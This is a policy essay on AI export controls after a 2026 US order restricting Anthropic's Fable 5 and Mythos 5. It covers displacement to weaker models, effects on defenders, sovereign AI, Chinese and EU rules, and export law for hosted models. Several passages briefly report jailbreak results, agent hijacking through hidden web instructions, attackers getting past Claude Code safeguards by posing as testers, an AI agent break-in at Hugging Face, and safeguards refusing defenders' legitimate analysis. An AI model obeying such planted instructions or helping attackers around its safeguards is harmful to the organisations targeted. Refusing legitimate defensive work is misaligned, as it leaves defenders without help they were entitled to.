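The bank in Frankfurt can't count on Beijing either. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* reports that China's commerce ministry has met large technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models. If those limits took effect, the bank would keep any weights it had already downloaded, which is an advantage over a hosted model. But it would stop getting better models, and in this field a year-old model is badly out of date.

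Selling freely to foreigners can also strengthen the competitors that the commercial argument warns about. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch compares the contest with China to a marathon that a runner can win only by running faster or by tripping the other runner. He prefers running faster. Distillation complicates this, because competitors can use the leader's model to improve their own. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. But a ban on foreign users mostly stops the honest ones, unless the developer switches the model off for everybody. Chinese laboratories have used fraudulent accounts for distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute.

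### Demand that moves out of sight

The security argument is that restrictions push people towards models with weaker safeguards and less supervision. Gomes (2026) develops it most fully in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Many countries have too little computing power to train a frontier model, so their companies and agencies must either send their data to a foreign host or download open weights. If governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects these users to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit what they do.

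The evidence for this comes from related fields. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. People do get around restrictions, but neither case involves a government control on a model, and neither shows whether the evasion did more harm than the restriction prevented. Gomes is mainly concerned with limits on open weights, not hosted models, and wants safeguards built into chips rather than no controls.

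The evidence is better on what users get when they switch. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the Manhattan Institute summarises the results. When testers used common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Attackers were also on average 12 times more likely to hijack an agent built on DeepSeek than one built on an American model, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. A hospital that moved from an American model to one of these would take on a serious risk.

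OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights did not cause the hijacking problem. But anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards against misuse, as Gomes concedes.

The displacement argument is much weaker for attackers than for hospitals. An attacker who loses an American model gains from the restriction only if the substitute is just as capable, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Some attackers clearly prefer American models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) notes that in November 2025 Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-backed group for using its coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests.

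Cody concludes that no export restriction could have prevented the attack. The case supports both sides. The attackers chose a hosted model over one they could have run unobserved, which suggests that losing access to it would have hindered them somewhat. But because the model was hosted, Anthropic could investigate and expose them.

### Defenders lose the same tools

A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Project Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the June shutdown, according to Cody, and the order took one of the best tools for this work away from American defenders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had completed the same attack more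 often.

Cody argues that the order did little for security because attackers could use GPT-5.5 instead. If so, defenders could use it too, and they lost little. If Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5, defenders lost a great deal, but the order also kept a valuable tool from attackers. In either case, critics need to explain why the same restriction hurts defenders more than attackers.

Restrictions can hinder defenders more than attackers, because defenders mostly obey the law and use models under their own names, while attackers lie about who they are or use stolen accounts. Defenders may also need help at short notice. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. The developers' safeguards, not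 an export order, caused the refusals, but officials make such refusals more likely when they press developers for stricter safeguards.

Export controls have accidentally covered defensive security tools before. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software", but defined it so vaguely that the control covered tools for legitimate security testing. After researchers and companies objected, the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule to implement the control. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, finds that controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods.

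Selective sharing, like the arrangement Commerce made for Mythos 5, answers much of this objection. It helps a power company already on the list, but it would not have helped a company like Hugging Face on the night of an attack unless the company already had approval. Governments that restrict a model therefore need a quick way to approve defenders who did not expect to need access.

### A laboratory's own researchers

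Under the June order, an engineer on a work visa who had helped build Fable 5's safeguards could not legally use the model to test a fix. If the order was meant to get a fault fixed, as Sacks said, it was counterproductive to lock out some of the people best able to fix it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect of such an order when they suggest that it locks out most of a laboratory's engineers. They base this on foreign-born people making up as much as 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories, but many of them have become American citizens or hold green cards, and the deemed-export rule exempts both groups. Nobody has published the number of Anthropic employees affected.

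Officials already knew about this problem. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business. The burden can also fall on customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies that use frontier models to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

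Officials can avoid most of this harm by exempting employees in the first letter. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks, and Anthropic had a new classifier ready by 30 June, so the order may well have slowed the repair but did not prevent it. A government that fears spies inside a laboratory has some reason to be careful with exemptions, but it could restrict who may copy the weights and still let foreign staff use the model on the company's servers.

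The longer-term worry is that talented foreigners will take jobs elsewhere. *AI in the grip of state control?*, a commentary in India's Mint, calls it a paradox that the United States built its lead on global talent and then shut foreign researchers out. A loss of talent is plausible if such orders become common, but there are no figures yet on researchers who left or turned down a job because of the June order.

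### Power without a stated limit

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that advanced AI needs guardrails but worries about the officials who apply them. It objects that the executive can declare a model unfit for release without publishing reasons or meeting any stated threshold, leaving the public to trust its judgment. A president could use this power to punish a company for a product that seemed "too woke" and cite safety as the reason. The AEI, a conservative think tank, similarly says that Commerce "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols in the June settlement.

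Cato's best example is the Federal Trade Commission, which reportedly began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The commission also intends to act against AI companies whose models show ideological bias, on the theory that the bias deceives consumers. A developer under investigation for a real safety failure would therefore have good reason to worry about how its chatbot discusses politics, even if the commission never mentioned the subject.

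Cato goes too far in claiming that a company cannot go to court when the government gives no reasons. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order within days, and Anthropic has fought the Pentagon in court. But such cases are harder to win when the government keeps its reasons secret.

This argument gives strong reason to limit the government's power to restrict models, but little reason to leave dangerous models alone. Published criteria, written reasons and review by a judge would meet most of Cato's objections, and Cato asks for a clear definition of the government's role. To justify leaving most releases alone, Cato would have to show that officials would abuse even a well-limited power often enough to outweigh the attacks it prevented. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes abuse easy to imagine, which is a reason to give officials no more power than the danger requires.

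## The view from countries that depend on foreign models

American critics of the June order mostly focus on the harm it did to American companies and defenders. In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, described a more basic worry for other governments. A country whose enemies use frontier models to search its software for flaws needs a comparable model to find those flaws first. Access to frontier models is therefore becoming part of national cyber defence, but in nearly every country a foreign government can revoke that access within days, and in June it took hours.

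The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked foundation models come from them. A country cut off from a foreign model can lose its use for defence while its attackers keep their access, because they can often get round the cut-off.

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger lies mostly in the future. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic neglect, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A country with little money almost certainly gets more protection from fixing those than from training a model.

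### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman, whose work Heath applies to American AI policy, set out the theory behind this worry in 2019 and called it "weaponised interdependence". A state at the hub of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect). SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' payment messages, has served both purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained its records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under sanctions.

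The June order closed a chokepoint. The panopticon effect has had less attention but applies equally to hosted models. For example, a ministry that asks an American model to check its code for flaws shows an American company where that code is weak. The ministry could avoid this by running the model at home, but not by securing a promise of uninterrupted access.

Woodward and Rogoyski add that coercion makes people look for a way out, and that repeated coercion makes them look harder.

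### What other governments said in June

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He wanted France included in the American scheme. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes his talks with leaders and executives about supplying the best models through trusted partners. Macron also promised more money for French AI in case France could not get access.

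British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded more calmly. He blamed nobody for the shutdown but said countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify afterwards, according to Techstrong IT's *Sovereignty Backlash Follows US Calls to Block Mythos Access in Europe*.

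Many politicians called for "sovereign AI", meaning national control over the models, computers and data a country depends on. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that a race to match the Americans might not be worthwhile if the gap is only a few percentage points. She would prefer Europe to build smaller, more efficient models. This makes sense for drafting letters or summarising records, but less so for cyber defence, where a slightly better model may find a serious flaw that a weaker one misses.

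Foreign governments kept negotiating after Lutnick lifted the controls. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU wanted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and in the meantime had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. An official from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) asked for strategic partners to have a role in the process, so that they would apply similar standards rather than have controls imposed on them.

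### Who tests first?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, tests leading companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

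Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or American agencies had already finished reviewing that model.

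The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This justifies a short head start, because anyone who has a model that can break into American networks can use it to do so. But a long one would waste the chance for a second evaluation by AISI, whose staff have years of experience with these tests and may catch what the first team missed.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy that Narayan had lobbied for. But the only model he named is Google's, whereas the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement did not establish whether AISI could now test Mythos 5.1. Asked how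 long the arrangement would last, Narayan said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", a remark also reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### What each remedy secures

Countries can respond in several ways, and most will need more than one. The costs below are rough figures from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Remedy | What it secures | What stays exposed | Cost |
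|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantee | Notice and consultation before a cut-off | The other government can break its word | Concessions in other areas |
| Domestic servers | Control over data and over any model the country already holds | Supply of chips and of new models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Stored open weights | A model that nobody can switch off | The model ages, and users can remove its safeguards | Free to download, but needs the servers above |
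| Pooled regional capability | More computing power than one small state can afford | Imported chips and disputes between partners | The EU aims to raise €200 billion |
| National frontier model | Independence from foreign developers | Imported chips, and falling behind | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027 |

#### Guarantees

Only a guarantee offers access to the most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access stops. Some countries have something to bargain with, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those chips. Others make policy concessions, as the UAE did when it accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology.

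A guarantee is hard to enforce against a government that believes it faces an emergency. Even so, a promise of 30 days' notice would give a hospital time to move to another model.

#### Servers and stored weights

To keep using a model if a foreign government cuts off access, a country needs to already hold the weights and run them on servers it controls. Renting space in a local data centre isn't enough. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the developer wherever the servers were.

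Moonshot recommends running its open-weight model Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost around $2 million to $3 million. A reserve for a whole government costs far more, because 64 chips can serve only a limited number of people at once. Woodward and Rogoyski advise practising the switch to the reserve regularly, so that the withdrawal of a foreign model weakens a service without stopping it.

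They also warn against relying on a website to supply the weights in a crisis. According to reports in July, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If a country had planned to download one from an American site as a backup, the US government might then be able to cut off both its main model and its backup.

#### Pooling, and going it alone

The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in the United States already has some 550,000. Nolan reports that a wider European package, released nine days before the June order, targets €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not decided how to pay for it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has suggested sharing computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. That would spread the cost, but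 the partners would have to agree in advance whose work comes first if they all lose access on the same day.

Almost no country can build its own frontier model. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a government that paid for one competitive model would soon need several times as much for the next. A single frontier training cluster also draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. But the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026.

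Most countries would therefore get the best value from keeping tested models in reserve on servers they control, while bargaining hard for access to frontier models. The reserve also strengthens their bargaining position, since a cut-off would hurt them less.

### The lesson of satellite navigation

The US military used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, so receivers could locate a ship only to within about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice, called selective availability, in May 2000, and civilian errors shrank roughly tenfold. The United States could still deny the service in a crisis.

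EU governments approved their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002, even though the United States was a longtime ally and had already stopped blurring civilian GPS signals. Galileo began service in December 2016. Russia revived its GLONASS system, and China completed BeiDou's worldwide coverage in 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars, and conclude that allies will pay for duplicate systems because they never fully believe a promise of access. An ordinary phone now uses several of these systems at once, so a European driver could still navigate without GPS.

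The parallel with satellite navigation helps predict what governments will attempt, but is less reliable for predicting whether they will succeed. Europe could take fourteen years to build its satellite system because a system that locates a ship to within a few metres stays useful for decades. AI models improve so quickly that one that took fourteen years to match Fable 5 would be too outdated to be useful.

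Depending on a model hosted by a foreign company gives that company's government more power than depending on GPS gives the United States. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below them and receive nothing back from users' phones, so the operator can't easily cut off one user or learn where anyone is going. A company that hosts a model can cut off individual users and see what they use it for.

Countries that depend on foreign AI models are in one respect better off than countries that depended on foreign satellites, because they can download open-weight models as an immediate substitute. This works only as long as somebody keeps releasing good ones.

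### What China's rules would restrict

China currently releases most of the best open-weight models. Its main tool for controlling them is a catalogue that bans the export of some technologies and requires permission to export a longer list of others, according to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). China added certain algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business.

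On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export-control catalogue, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26; 23 of the 40 concern AI. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters had to comply immediately with an interim rule that lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, which requires them to register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that came with such a requirement.

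Reports differ on which models China's draft export controls would cover. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft covers models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The models must also have at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) instead treats the data as a separate ground for control and adds a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American rule of 2025. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its size alone would bring it within the proposed thresholds as Shivam describes them. Under the Straits Times account, officials would also have to show that Moonshot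 had trained it on important data.

China's proposed export controls on AI exempt technology that is already public. They also exempt hosted access, so foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites and apps. A company that installed a covered model on servers abroad would be exporting it, though it might get a licence automatically if it owned the servers. The state-run Global Times reports in *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the Commerce Ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source development, which means exports can go ahead once the company registers them.

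The Chinese draft would control model weights but leave hosted services running, which is almost the reverse of American practice. In June the US government cut off a running service, though its export rules mostly do not restrict published weights. A bank that uses an American hosted model and keeps a Chinese open-weight model in reserve could therefore be subject to American controls on the first and Chinese controls on the second.

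The draft would not end Chinese open releases if the automatic licences work as promised. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop these releases, without stopping them now. Beijing could make the automatic licences discretionary without changing the list of technologies, which is another reason to store weights early.

Beijing has also considered controls on people. During talks with AI companies in July, officials suggested making the theft or leak of an AI system a national-security offence, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. The catalogue does not regulate such trips.

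### European and British rules

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation works much like the American rules. It has a common list of controlled items, and national authorities grant the licences. The list that took effect in November 2025 has entries for quantum computers and advanced chips but none for AI model weights. It does cover software "specially designed" to create or control intrusion tools, but that hardly describes a general-purpose model. Software in the public domain is exempt.

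An authority can still require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be meant for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. If the French developer Mistral planned to send model weights to a weapons maker in such a country, French officials could stop it with a notice similar to an American is-informed letter. The power applies only to particular uses, so it would not support a ban on all foreigners.

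Britain kept the European export control framework when it left the EU and has since added its own entries for quantum and chip technology, but not for model weights. It has similar powers over unlisted items. The Export Control Act 2002 protects ordinary scientific communication and publication, unless a restriction is necessary. Ministers can also block the sale or licensing of sensitive technology under a separate investment law. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

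None of these laws can make an American company supply a model. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it gives officials published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. But the Act regulates models that companies offer in Europe, so a company can avoid it by not offering its model there.

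### A different model for each country

The United States may not need to cut countries off from its models if it can give them weaker versions. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that close allies such as Japan and Britain will negotiate for better models and shorter delays, while other countries get more limited versions under closer monitoring. This system would rank countries by the capabilities of the models they could use, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule ranked them by the chips and weights they could receive.

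Arms exports offer a precedent. Congress barred foreign sales of the F-22 fighter, and Japan, which had wanted it, bought the F-35 instead. But a developer can change what a hosted model does for a particular customer at any time, whereas an aircraft stays much the same after delivery.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, so a developer could already run a single set of weights for the whole world and vary the safeguards by country. A power company in Osaka might be allowed to test an attack on its own network while one in São Paulo was refused. The Brazilian company might not know why, because a refusal based on its country could look exactly like an ordinary safety refusal. Brazil's government would need people who can test the version the country gets. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this kind of expertise costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

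In September anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only American organisations had Mythos 5.1. No government has published a ranking of countries for access to hosted models. Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington openly agree on one with its allies, including what determines each country's level, when access can stop and what protects a country from suddenly losing it. In return, allies would report incidents and limit who else could use the models.

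Such a bargain would be better than another evening letter, but it depends on the United States keeping its lead. Once anyone can download a model as capable as those in the top tier, a country near the bottom has little reason to accept the terms.

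## Does export law reach a model that stays on its server?

If American officials rank countries by the hosted models they may use, they will need legal power to deny someone access to a model that never leaves an American data centre. In June the Commerce Department acted as though export law already gave it that power. But when a customer in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, only the answer is sent back, and the weights stay on the server. Lawyers disagree about whether that exchange is an export, and no court has ruled on it.

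The answer depends largely on what the government wants to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model. The definitions in the EAR fit the weights best, some outputs fairly well, and ordinary use badly.

### What the definitions cover

Most technology entries on the Commerce Control List cover only part of the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. They cover the "required" part, meaning the information responsible for getting the item to the performance that the list controls. If the list controlled lasers above a certain power, for example, only the know-how that takes a laser past that limit would be "required". Instructions for polishing mirrors would not be, even if they were necessary to build the laser, because they are just as useful for building a weaker one.

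Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. A deemed export happens inside the country, when technology or source code is released to a foreign person. A release occurs when the foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on to them in speech or writing. Source code is a program as its programmers wrote it. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

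### The weights

A developer that copies its weights to a server in Paris has clearly sent something out of the country, but it is less clear that the weights count as "technology" under the EAR. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's examples of technology include "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it can't have been meant to refer to chatbots.

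Weights could instead count as software. They would then resemble object code, since a computer can run them but a person can't read them. This would make little difference to a shipment abroad, because the EAR cover software too, but it would matter for a laboratory's staff. Giving a copy to a French engineer in San Francisco is a deemed export to France if the weights are technology, but not if the law treats them like object code. The AI Diffusion Rule listed weights as technology, but BIS has since deleted that entry.

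### Outputs

Export law mostly applies to information regardless of who or what wrote it. A detailed design for a missile guidance system needs an export licence whether it was produced by an engineer or a chatbot. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, by researchers at the Law Reform Institute, argues this for both the EAR and the ITAR. The ITAR control "technical data", meaning information needed to design, produce or operate weapons and other military items.

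The institute tested models from four leading American developers, with help from an expert who had classified military items for the State Department. The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control, in at least one category of military equipment. The institute didn't measure how often this happened or build a way to check whether the answers were right, so the test shows only that models can produce such information.

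Models learn largely from public material, and both the EAR and the ITAR exempt information that is already public. The article argues that a model's output can still be controlled, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and because some material on the internet does not meet the ITAR's narrower test for being public. Both points are sound. The article also argues that a private answer to one user is not publication. This is true, but it matters only if the information has not already been published. If a design is already on an open website, repeating it in a chat does not bring it back under the EAR.

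The company that hosts the model is probably the exporter, since the user abroad is the recipient and the company decides who gets access. Civil penalties for export violations do not require intent, so a company could be liable even for an answer that a user got by tricking the model.

Outputs are also closest to what worried the government in June. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could be "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. The Commerce Control List covers information used to develop "intrusion software" but exempts people who report flaws to software makers or respond to attacks. An answer that taught someone to build such software might therefore need a licence, while the same model's report of a flaw to the program's maker would not.

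That theory would support an order to block certain answers. It is a poor basis for cutting off everyone who might ask for them, unless the developer's filters are so bad that nothing else would work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Lutnick did not rely on the theory. He imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not mention individual outputs.

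If regulators enforced the rules on outputs strictly, they could bring a case against every large developer. Deciding whether one technical answer needs a licence can take an expert hours and requires knowing the user's nationality and location, which users can fake. The article therefore recommends that BIS and the State Department concentrate on the most sensitive fields and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. That seems sensible, because a strict rule would lead developers to refuse lawful questions from students and engineers on whole subjects, such as aerospace.

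### Use of the running model

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS said that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export. It gave this view in advisory opinions, its written answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to them.

In a January 2009 opinion on providers that let customers store data or run programs on the provider's computers, BIS concluded that supplying computing power is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Sending the customer a program to install can still be an export. In a second opinion, in January 2011, BIS concluded that a provider doesn't need a deemed-export licence for foreign technicians who can see a customer's controlled data while maintaining the system. Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that the opinions put the burden of compliance on the customer.

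The third opinion, from November 2014, covers the situation closest to that of a hosted AI model. A company had asked about online shops where customers use a program "in the cloud" without downloading it. BIS (2014) confirmed that these customers were not receiving an export of software. But Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* quotes the opinion's qualification that "there may be export of technology in this context".

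This qualification helps the government. A customer who runs a photo editor on an American server gets back their own picture with better colours, whereas a customer of Fable 5 may get back knowledge they did not have before. BIS did not consider such a service in any of the three opinions, and it never promised that information sent to a user would be exempt. *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (National Law Review, 2014) warned that a provider comes under the EAR as soon as it transmits any technology to the user.

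The government can also point to distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by questioning it. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce will likely argue that anyone who can do this has, in effect, received the model. American developers themselves complain about distillation, so the concern isn't far-fetched.

But neither argument is enough to justify the June order. The 2014 qualification covers only answers that contain controlled technology, not a contract or a cake recipe. As for distillation, BIS explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that a release must actually reveal technology, and that potential access is not enough. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison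 is persuasive, at least for someone who asks a few dozen questions a day, because distilling a model takes an enormous number. The risk therefore justifies limits on bulk use more than a ban on every foreign user.

Lutnick's wording also fits hosted access awkwardly. According to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, he used the EAR's terms for sending, taking and releasing an item, and none of them obviously describes answering a customer's question. Anthropic could in theory have kept serving foreigners on that basis, but it would have risked criminal penalties. Lutnick almost certainly meant to cover hosted access, because the letter of 26 June, which Axios quotes, exempted organisations that used Mythos 5 on servers and did not receive its weights. They would have needed no exemption unless he thought that using the model required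 a licence.

Since 2024, American courts have not had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They are also wary when an agency suddenly reinterprets its own rules in a way that penalises people who relied on the old reading. Cloud companies had relied on the three opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. A court that reached the question would probably have decided that ordinary use of Fable 5 was not an export.

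### Lutnick's two legal grounds

Even if use of a model is an export, Commerce needs a rule that requires a licence for it. Lutnick cited two. The first was ECRA section 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under section 4817, government departments jointly identify these technologies and invite public comment, and Commerce then controls their export. The statute also allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required, so Commerce may use an is-informed letter.

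The difficulty is that the departments had not identified the technology as the statute requires. The congressional letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published, raised this point, and Kessler's testimony confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. Commerce can answer that interim controls exist for cases that can't wait, and that BIS asked for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018. But a request for comments about a whole field is not a finding about a particular model. The statute lets Commerce speed up the control of a technology once the departments have identified it, and it is a stretch to read it as letting Commerce skip that step.

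Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns diversion to military-intelligence users in China, Russia, Venezuela and certain other countries. This clause helps the government because it also covers items that are not on the Commerce Control List. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk.

This section names particular users in particular countries, so a worldwide requirement fits it poorly. Commerce would have to say that any foreigner might pass the model to Chinese military intelligence. The best defence is that a hosted model is unusually easy to divert because a spy needs only a user's password, but an American's password would work just as well, and Lutnick left Americans in the United States free to use the models. A narrower order could have covered users in the named countries, accounts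 that hid their location, and anyone else officials had reason to suspect. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or use.

### Three users

The choice of what to control makes a large difference to individuals. Three examples are a Canadian lawyer in Toronto who works for an American customer of Anthropic, a French engineer on a work visa who handles model weights at Anthropic's San Francisco offices, and a user in Shenzhen who persuades the model to produce controlled technical data about a military radar.

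| | Control on weights | Control on outputs | Control on any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian lawyer | No licence | None for most dual-use information; perhaps one for military data | Licence, even to draft a contract |
| French engineer | Licence to handle the weights, if they count as technology | Licence only for answers with information that needs one for France | Licence, even to test a safeguard |
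| User in Shenzhen | No licence | Licence for the radar data, which the State Department would normally refuse | Licence for every question |

A control on weights does not stop the user in Shenzhen, the only one of the three who has obtained something dangerous. A control on any use stops that user, but also the lawyer and the engineer. A control on outputs comes closest to separating harmful from harmless use, but Anthropic would have to recognise that the radar data is dangerous and know that the user is in Shenzhen.

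The lawyer's American employer also faces a risk. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a company can unknowingly give foreign staff access to a restricted model, for example through a sales tool that forwards their questions to it. Commerce has withdrawn the June order, so none of the three now needs a licence just to use Fable 5, but the rules on controlled information in the answers still apply.

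### The 0Y521 holding category

Commerce could have used a more orderly method, the EAR's temporary category 0Y521, which is for items that warrant control but are not yet on the Commerce Control List. BIS can add an item to the category quickly if the Defense and State Departments agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. The entry normally lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

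BIS used the category for AI in January 2020, when it listed certain software that trains neural networks to pick out objects in satellite images and required a licence for every destination except Canada. Mayer Brown suggests a similar entry for frontier models once officials have identified which technical features worry them. Developers could then check their models against a published description, and Commerce would need the agreement of two other departments.

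Such an entry would determine whether the model is a controlled item, but not whether a person who uses it on an American server has received an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a bill to fill that gap, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter. According to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that, if the bill became law, Commerce could apply its existing controls to such access when use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

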